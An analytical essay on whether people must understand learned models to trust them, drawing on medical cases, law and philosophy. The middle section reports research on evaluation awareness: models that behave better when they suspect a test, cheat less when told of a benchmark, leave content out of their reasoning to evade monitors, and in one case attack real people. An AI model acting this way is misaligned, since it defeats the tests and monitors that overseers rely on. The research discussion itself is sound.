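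Those models were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight, scored 0.77. Given 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the network would put about 14 in the wrong order and logistic regression about 23.

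The team chose logistic regression anyway, because of an if-then rule that a different program had learned from patient records. According to the rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Any physician would know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

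Accuracy scores could not have revealed the problem. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 5% of asthmatic patients died with intensive care and 20% would have died at home. A model that predicts 5% is correct about the old records, including any that the researchers held back for testing, because those patients had intensive care too. Raising the prediction to 20% would lower its score. The error does harm only once a hospital relies on the prediction and sends asthmatic patients home. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Here the hospital would cause the shift by using the model.

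Caruana and colleagues reason that if the rule-learning program had picked up the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The team knew how to fix that error, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually prompt care, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective and recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had made the asthma mistake as well, but the researchers could see its negative weight on asthma and change it.

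The 2015 paper applied a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model is a sum:

risk score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *g*₁(age, cancer) + …

Training determines the shape of each function, which people can view as a graph. The model has 46 terms for single facts and 10 for pairs of facts. The score is in log odds, so the baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. Together they raise the score to at least about −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of about 30%. A physician can see how much each fact contributed and dispute any of those contributions.

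Readability did not cost accuracy on these patients:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single facts only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

Random forests and LogitBoost are learned models that combine many small decision rules and are hard for people to read. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary of the same research, reports that the additive model performs as well as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

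The asthma effect showed up again, and the researchers could delete or redraw the term. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, two similar patterns that the original team had missed. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients in that range. Hospital staff had apparently recorded every normal heart rate as zero. In a talk two years later, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 and said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

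This is probably the best single case for premise 3, but the researchers didn't strictly need to read a model to find the error. Anyone can take a patient's record, change asthma from "no" to "yes" and run the neural network again. If the predicted risk falls, something is wrong. Testing each of a patient's 46 facts this way takes 46 runs, and testing every pair takes 1,035, which is trivial for a computer. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, in Nautilus, describes a similar test by Dhruv Batra and colleagues on a network that answered questions about pictures. They tracked where the network looked and found that, when asked whether a room had drapes, it looked for a bed and ignored the windows, presumably because rooms with drapes in its training pictures were often bedrooms. The researchers discovered this from the network's behaviour, without explaining its weights.

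Somebody also has to recognise when a pattern is wrong. Physicians saw that the asthma rule was dangerous because they knew about asthma and how hospitals treat it. A reader without that knowledge could have studied the rule carefully and still approved it. Caruana and colleagues state that their model describes correlations, so people need other evidence to determine whether chest pain lowers the risk of death or only leads to earlier treatment.

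Reading and probing a model both work less well when it has many more inputs. The paper's second model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days from 3,956 facts about each one, which make about 7.8 million pairs. The researchers looked at the six most important terms for each of three patients instead of trying to read the whole model.

Rejecting the network could also harm patients. It had scored 0.86 against the weaker model's 0.77 at picking out those who would die, so the weaker model would send home some people whom the network would have admitted. The team could not compare that harm with the harm from errors it hadn't found, and chose the risk it could inspect. Whether that choice is defensible depends on how large the gap in accuracy is. Nautilus describes an insurance company that made the same choice when Dmitry Malioutov of IBM offered it an accurate neural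 network and a less accurate set of rules. It chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business.

### Intellectual debt

The pneumonia team had to decide about one model at a time, but the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain is more worried about what happens when organisations adopt a great many. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) uses the title phrase for what people take on when they learn that something works without learning why. As with a loan, they get the benefit first, and sometimes they never find the explanation. Drug companies have long taken on this kind of debt. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and an explanation of how it works came in 1995. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil still states that its mechanism is unknown.

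Zittrain models intellectual debt on technical debt, the later work programmers create for themselves when they patch a system quickly and leave it more complicated. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland installed a routine software update, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. The bank took days to work out what had happened and replay the transactions in the right order. Similarly, Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, which pushed the nose up, and the software it added to correct this contributed to two crashes.

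Zittrain argues that most learned models add intellectual debt because they give answers without a theory. As a result, people can't predict how a model will handle unusual inputs. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle that the system classified as a rifle from every angle.

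The debt grows when one model's answers become another model's data. Zittrain cites research on models that engineers build into larger systems and then forget, while the training data go out of date and the accuracy declines. A hospital might use predicted pneumonia risk to forecast how many beds it needs, and use that forecast to schedule nurses. If an engineer then corrects the asthma error in the risk model, the bed forecast will be off because the bed model learned from the uncorrected scores, and the nursing schedule will be off too. This can happen even though each model passed its own test and the correction improved the risk model. Nobody can predict how the correction will affect the bed model without knowing what the bed model relied on. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of systems, from 45 pairs among ten systems to 4,950 among 100.

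In a 1996 experiment described in Nautilus, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used an automatic search to design an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart. The circuit worked almost perfectly with fewer parts than an engineer would have used, but some of the parts it needed weren't connected to the others. Thompson found that they affected the rest through slight electromagnetic interference, which engineers normally try to eliminate. Someone checking the wiring diagram for interactions would have missed this. The circuit failed when he copied the design onto another batch of components or changed the temperature.

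However, Zittrain's most serious examples of accumulation involve software that people wrote by hand. Somebody at the bank and at Boeing presumably understood each piece. XCON's engineers had the same trouble with 6,200 rules, though they could read every one. Even two very simple rules can interact badly. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two new copies of an ordinary textbook about flies on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million each. He worked out that one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's program set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. Nobody was watching the combined effect, and the book eventually reached more than $23 million.

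So opacity is not the reason, or at least not the main reason, that interactions are hard to predict. It seems to matter more after something has gone wrong. Eisen could diagnose the fault from a few days of prices because each seller was multiplying the other's price by a fixed number, and either seller could have fixed it with a price limit. If both had used large learned models, someone could still have noticed the absurd price and imposed the limit, but it would have been much harder to work out how else the models might interact.

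It's often reasonable to carry intellectual debt. People took aspirin for 98 years before anyone could explain how it worked, and they would have been worse off waiting. Drug regulators manage this debt by requiring trials and collecting reports of side effects. The comparison is weaker for a model whose owner keeps retraining it and connecting it to new systems, because aspirin stays the same after the trial.

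### Models that recognise tests

Trials of aspirin work partly because aspirin can't behave differently when somebody is studying it. The same was true of the expert system MYCIN, which had no rule for checking whether a patient was real. Current language models, however, can often recognize when people are probably testing them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it may change how a model behaves.

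A small calculation shows why this could matter so much. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe. A safe model passes their test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe becomes

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%

Now suppose an unsafe model usually recognises the test and behaves well for the occasion, so it passes 90% of the time:

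0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 9.5%

Evaluators learn almost nothing from a good test result if an unsafe model could recognise the test and behave as a safe one would. Repeating the test a thousand times would not help much, because an unsafe model that recognises it once would probably recognise it again.

Models have mentioned tests increasingly often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15 percent of its behavioural audits, against 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results from its pre-release tests of newer models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its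 chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, that an evaluator was reading that reasoning.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the clearest evidence that a model can act on the thought that it may be in a test, rather than just consider it. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, edited the reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model, and counted how often it then took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning in other runs. The belief that it was in a test made o3 behave better, so the test results looked better than they should have. Apollo was arguing for more access to companies' models when it published these figures, but an experiment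 that changes only the reasoning is much stronger evidence than a count of how often models mention tests.

A quick experiment on a newer model found an even larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation where it could cheat on a task, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When an added line said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

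Evaluators can't solve this just by reading what models write. Apollo reports that Anthropic's own analysis of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found that the model voiced awareness of a test in 0.8% of cases and showed internal signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers used such internal signs to score audit transcripts, and 43% scored high for test awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers don't know how much to discount the good results. AISI has had the same difficulty with its own tests, in which neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute could not rule out that the models were behaving differently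 because they recognised an evaluation.

If tests before release are weak evidence, people can still monitor models in use. Companies commonly have one AI model read another's actions and chain of thought and block anything dangerous. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected.

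One of those properties is that models have had to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The result doesn't show how often models leave things out unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is difficult to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

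A year and a half earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to look inside the models. Nobody writes a model's aims into it, he argues, so training might unintentionally produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He concedes that nobody had solid evidence of this from real use, but thinks that is partly because nobody could observe a model thinking this way. In a passage that Reece (2025) quotes, he calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He wants something like a very accurate MRI scan for models. Anthropic has an interest in persuading people that the problem is both serious and solvable, and his argument is hard to refute because it treats the missing evidence as partly a result of the problem. But if a model can recognise tests and reason without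 writing, its behaviour in tests and its written reasoning are weaker evidence than they look, and examining the network is one of the few other options.

The best evidence against this argument comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. If that holds generally, test results have been too pessimistic. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

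This is consistent with the other findings, though it may not seem so. The line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. A model's behavior apparently depends more on what it infers the test is about than on whether it detects a test, and the effect can go in either direction. Evaluators can correct for results they know are too good, but here they would have to know what each model had inferred about each test.

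A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against real people uninvolved in the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a belief that it was being tested can't fully explain its behaviour.

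Better tests might solve much of this without anyone understanding the inside of a model. Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, before anyone outside the company had read the code. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is the equivalent for AI models. It works for common behaviour, but if a model would do something catastrophic once in a million uses, the comparison would probably reveal this only after the harm had occurred.

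Specialists are divided on how much can be learned from scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews, lists this as one of the main disagreements. It also finds that existing oversight methods largely work for current systems, but depend on features of those systems that may not last.

### Reasons owed to the people judged

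People affected by a model's decisions may want more than an assurance that it is usually right. If a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant only that its model is 99% accurate, she doesn't know whether the model was wrong in her case, or what she could do about it. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations of such decisions because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. Even if a system is perfectly accurate, people need to know how the institution makes its decisions so that they can plan for them, and can notice and protest when it has treated them badly.

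European law partly recognises this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. When the "right to explanation" was still new, Nautilus pointed out that legislators had not specified what transparency meant. The EU Court of Justice partly clarified this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk.

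The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might meet this requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. To protect a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

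The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two further duties, both for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or judging creditworthiness. Article 86 entitles a person seriously affected by a decision to a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it. Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that the staff who supervise it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, and override or stop it.

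The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until as late as December 2027 for uses like these. A refused customer can therefore rely most safely for now on the duty in the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

The court's suggestion about different data reveals a weakness in the philosophical argument, at least as a case against opaque models. A company can find out what would have changed a result by changing an input and running the model again. In the small network worked by hand earlier, changing where the patient caught the infection moved the output from 0.79 to 0.39, and a person can report that without interpreting any of the weights. If the law requires only this, a company can comply without understanding its model much better than before.

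Human decision-makers are not obviously better. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why their own rules were correct, and a loan officer may well give a respectable reason for a decision he made on instinct. An applicant might reasonably choose an accurate model that gives no reasons over a prejudiced official who gives plausible ones.

Knowing what would have changed a decision is only part of what a person needs to challenge it. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, and she learns that it would have approved her at a different address. She can now object to the use of addresses to judge people, and somebody at the bank has to defend it. Rerunning the model can't justify the rule. The bank might offer statistics showing that people at her address default more often, and she might reply that judging her this way is unfair even if the statistics are true. They can have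 that argument without either of them knowing how the network works, as long as they know that the address made the difference. But a successful challenge also requires someone with the power to change the decision. Robodebt's victims could identify the averaging error, but for years this did most of them little good.

### What kind of understanding each argument needs

Premise 3 refers to "understanding why the system produces the outputs it does", which involves more than one kind of knowledge. In the pneumonia case, it meant knowing which facts raised or lowered the predicted risk, and knowing enough medicine to see that asthma shouldn't lower it. Someone who had memorised every weight in the neural network but knew nothing about asthma care would have missed the error.

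To control intellectual debt, people need to know which systems use the outputs of others, what data the systems learned from, and how the combination responds when somebody changes a part. An organisation could know this even if each model is opaque. XCON's maintainers found that people can lack this knowledge even when the rules are readable.

Evaluation awareness gives people a specific reason to look inside a network, because they need to know whether a model's beliefs about a test are affecting what it does. Apollo describes how Anthropic suppressed internal patterns related to test awareness in two models and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase. Anthropic had to locate those patterns, which it could do without having to explain the rest of the network. Even then, people would want to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

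A person contesting a decision needs to know which facts about her determined it, and needs someone who can justify relying on those facts. This requires understanding an individual decision, usually one about credit or employment.

None of these obviously requires a full account of how a large learned model works, so premise 4 proves less than it appears to. Even if nobody has such an account, people may still know enough to find the asthma error or explain why a phone contract was refused. They are much less able to predict how a model like Mythos 5.2 will behave once it concludes that nobody is testing it.

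## The argument that reliable results are enough

Critics of premise 3 accept that learned models make errors that good scores conceal, but they argue that people can find those errors by testing, without anyone understanding why a model produces its outputs. They add that an explanation is often a poor substitute for a test. Many of their examples come from medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that they know work but can't explain.

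### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that people who insist on explanations are wrong to take experts such as structural engineers as their model. Swartout built XPLAIN to give reasons drawn from known causes, and a structural engineer can do the same when she calculates how a bridge would behave with thinner beams or heavier traffic, because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors often lack such complete knowledge. Aspirin is one example, and another is lithium, which they had prescribed for fifty years without being sure why it stabilised mood.

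London thinks plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Other doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, because of a theory about how the drugs acted. Clinical trials eventually showed that both theories were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

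London concludes that where people know little about causes, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a theory of why it should. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because its staff can read it will miss diagnoses that the more accurate model would have made. London calls this preference a "lethal prejudice" unless it gives patients something in return. He adds that readable models can also mislead, since a doctor who sees that a model links some fact to a lower risk may decide that the fact protects people. On his reading, the pneumonia network was right about asthmatic patients under the hospital's usual care, and using it for a different decision would have been the error.

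London sets strict conditions for using an opaque model. Regulators should approve it for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific diseases. Developers should test it on data from several places and look for when it fails. Before doctors rely on it, a trial should compare it with current practice and measure results that matter to patients. Audits should continue afterwards.

His comparison with drugs depends on those conditions. A drug trial measures what happens to the people who take the drug, while a test on old records measures only whether a model's predictions match what happened to patients whom doctors treated without the model. A model with a high AUC on old records is roughly like a drug that has done well in the laboratory, and half the drugs that reach the large final trials still fail there.

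### Getting the benefits of interpretability in other ways

Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a single "black box problem" to solve. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. She thinks that calling opacity the problem makes interpretability look like the only possible solution.

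Suppose a bank worries that its lending model treats women unfairly. Testing the model's decisions would address that worry directly, while interpreting its weights might not. The bank's engineers could take 1,000 real applications, change only the applicant's sex, run the model again and count how many decisions change. The model might still discriminate indirectly, for instance through occupation, so they would also check whether the women it rejects would have repaid as often as the men it accepts. To find out, the bank would have to lend to some rejected applicants.

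This works well when people know which problems to look for. The pneumonia researchers rejected their network because it might have errors they had not thought of, and nobody can design a test for a problem without some idea of what it is. With a readable model, people can come across such a problem by accident. Krishnan's argument is therefore stronger for discrimination, which banks and regulators know to look for, than for problems nobody expects.

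### Whether people meet the standard themselves

Another argument is that critics expect more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that officials who grant parole or loans rely heavily on impressions they can't put into words. They quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than an unshaven one. People are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing respectable ones afterwards, so their stated reasons are not a record of how they decided.

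Zerilli and colleagues still think people should have a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They want it to resemble the explanations people give one another, which mention the few considerations that counted most. A judge's written reasons don't describe her neurons, and a rejected applicant would probably learn less from an account of a network's weights than from a plain sentence giving the main reasons.

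There is some evidence for the double standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. But this doesn't settle which standard is wrong, because someone who learns that judges are opaque could reasonably ask judges for better reasons.

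Hill sets out the argument in two premises in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand that it be more transparent. The second premise is weaker, because two deciders can be equally opaque and still differ in how much harm their opacity does. Everyone knows from experience how people go wrong when they are tired, prejudiced or in a hurry. If one judge has an unusual bias against some kind of defendant, it affects that judge's cases, and someone else hears the appeal. If every court in a country used the same model, its bias would affect cases everywhere, and a second court would get the same answer. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher standard.

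Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that researchers who rely on an opaque model can't be certain why it gave its output, but scientists who work without AI can't be certain of their conclusions either, because any generalisation from observed cases may turn out to be wrong. That is true, but the size of the uncertainty is what matters in practice. Anyone who argues that people may rely on an opaque model has to say what counts as good evidence that it is usually right.

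### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the most developed version of this argument. It adapts process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a tree in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about the retina.

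Durán and Formanek applied this to computer simulations. They compared the problem to one in mathematics, where nobody can check a statement about all whole numbers one number at a time, so mathematicians use proofs that cover every number at once. People can't check every step of a long simulation either, so they need other grounds for believing its result. Durán and Formanek named four: checks of the program against its specification and against the world, tests of whether the results hold after small changes, the track record of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

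Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to learned models. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. Reliability here includes a tendency to be right as well as a track record. Ten correct answers reached by luck don't make a model reliable, but a model that would usually be right over a suitable range of cases is reliable even if nobody has run those cases yet.

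People can't observe a tendency directly, so Durán lists *reliability indicators*, which are the kinds of evidence that count for or against it:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, error rates, the quality of the data and code, and how well the algorithm copes with data unlike its training data.
- **Scientific practice** covers whether the algorithm draws on accepted concepts and theories, and whether people who know the subject helped to build it.
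- **Social assessment** means that other researchers test the outputs, try to replicate them and argue about them.

None of these is enough alone, and their importance varies by case. They can also count against a system. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, had poorly tested software, cryptic error messages and no backup to catch a failure. Those faults were reason enough not to rely on it, whether or not anyone could follow a particular calculation.

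Durán's main example is a neural network that was supposed to recognise criminals by their faces. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network used features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and its AUC was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs rather than just memorising them.

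Someone could trace exactly how Wu and Zhang's network got from the curve of a man's mouth to the label "criminal" and still have no reason to believe the label. The network is transparent in that sense, but Durán considers it unreliable. Laws define what counts as a crime, and whether someone commits one depends on circumstances that a face doesn't show. Wu and Zhang used none of the existing research on either subject.

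An AUC measures only how well the network ranks criminals above other people, but Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. The share of flagged people who are criminals depends on how common criminals are in the group being tested. Suppose the network flags 90% of criminals and 10% of everyone else. Among the photographs, it would flag about 657 criminals and 112 others, so 85% of those flagged would be criminals. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are criminals, it would flag 90 criminals and 990 others, so only 8% of those flagged would be criminals.

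The example shows a little less about transparency than Durán wants it to. He argues that Wu and Zhang reason in a circle, because they justify the output by the inner functions that produced it. But an AUC is calculated by comparing outputs with known answers, and Durán himself lists accuracy among the indicators of reliability. The case mainly shows that accuracy is not enough. If Wu and Zhang had looked at what drove the scores and found, for example, that it was facial expression, they might have seen the problem sooner. Durán allows in a footnote that a defender of explanations could say this.

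The reason to reject the network also comes from knowing something about crime. Durán's theory therefore requires people to understand the domain and roughly how the system relates to it, but not the steps behind each output. This is more modest than the claim that good results are enough, and it is close to the view of the physicians who distrusted the asthma rule.

A drug search shows how the indicators can work together. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches a large map of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other researchers objected that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The original team accepted that limit, and further laboratory tests supported the proposal. Durán also imagines a version of the system that finds a drug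 by pattern-matching alone, with no medical knowledge built in. He thinks researchers shouldn't take its answer at face value, but could believe it once clinical trials had shown that the drug worked.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

The best evidence for relying on an opaque model is a trial that compares what happens to people when decisions are made with and without its help. Sweden's MASAI trial did this for breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with a commercial learned model called Transpara.

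The model scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, as Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The model also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University, where several of the researchers work.

The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim figures for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

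Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. This is a good test of an opaque system because it counts cancers that screening failed to catch, without anyone having to judge what the model should have detected. The detection figures in the table come from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

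| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 12% lower than the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if the results ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than the standard one, so it narrowly passed. The trial shows that a hospital can cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% without a large increase in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

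The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped these women, or some of the cancers might never have harmed them. The expert panel takes the more favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The published outcomes don't include deaths from breast cancer.

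The researchers didn't have to explain any of the model's scores to get these results. The trial could also detect a kind of error that old records conceal. A trial of the pneumonia network's advice would have changed who got intensive care and counted the resulting deaths. In MASAI the scores changed how many people looked at each mammogram, so any harm from this would tend to show up as interval cancers.

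However, trained radiologists still read every mammogram in the trial, so its results are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the model worked alone. An average over a whole population can also hide harm to a small group. Each half of the trial had only about 80 to 95 interval cancers, so a group containing 2% of the women would have had about two. If AI had doubled that number, nobody could have distinguished the increase from chance.

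### What a clean record proves

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models matters insofar as it threatens two practical aims. A model should work on new patients as well as on those in the test, and doctors should make good decisions with the models.

For the first of these, a simple calculation shows how much a test can establish. Suppose a model handles *n* cases without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

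(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |

A record of no failures in 3,000 cases is good enough for many purposes, but it is poor evidence for a system that makes ten million decisions a year if each failure could kill somebody. Reducing the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many cases, and somebody has to know the right answer in each one.

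The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases come from 30 hospitals, with 100 from each, and the model fails on every image from a certain make of scanner. If each hospital uses one make, the test effectively has only 30 independent cases. The bound is then about 10%, so one hospital in ten could have a scanner on which the model always fails. Large test sets can easily have this problem. Larsen and colleagues compared versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammography examinations, but these came from 47,840 women at two centres, and every image came from the same model of machine.

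It also assumes that the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. If a fraction *s* of the new cases are of a kind that was absent from the test, the failure rate in use is

(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q*

where *q* is the failure rate on the new kind. The test limits *p* but reveals nothing about *q*, which could be anything up to 1. Suppose a million clean cases have put *p* below 3 in a million. If 1% of patients then turn out to be of a new kind, on which the model fails half the time, it will fail about 5,000 times in every million uses. A language model that recognises tests is an extreme case of this, because every real use may then differ from the test in a way that matters to the model.

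Reliabilists can reply that this is why they ask for more than a clean record. London would restrict a model to the conditions in which it has been tested, and Durán accepts that algorithms may be reliable only locally. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system built in the United States to recommend cancer treatments. Comparing its recommendations with what doctors in South Korea and Denmark thought best was enough to show that only a fraction matched or nearly matched.

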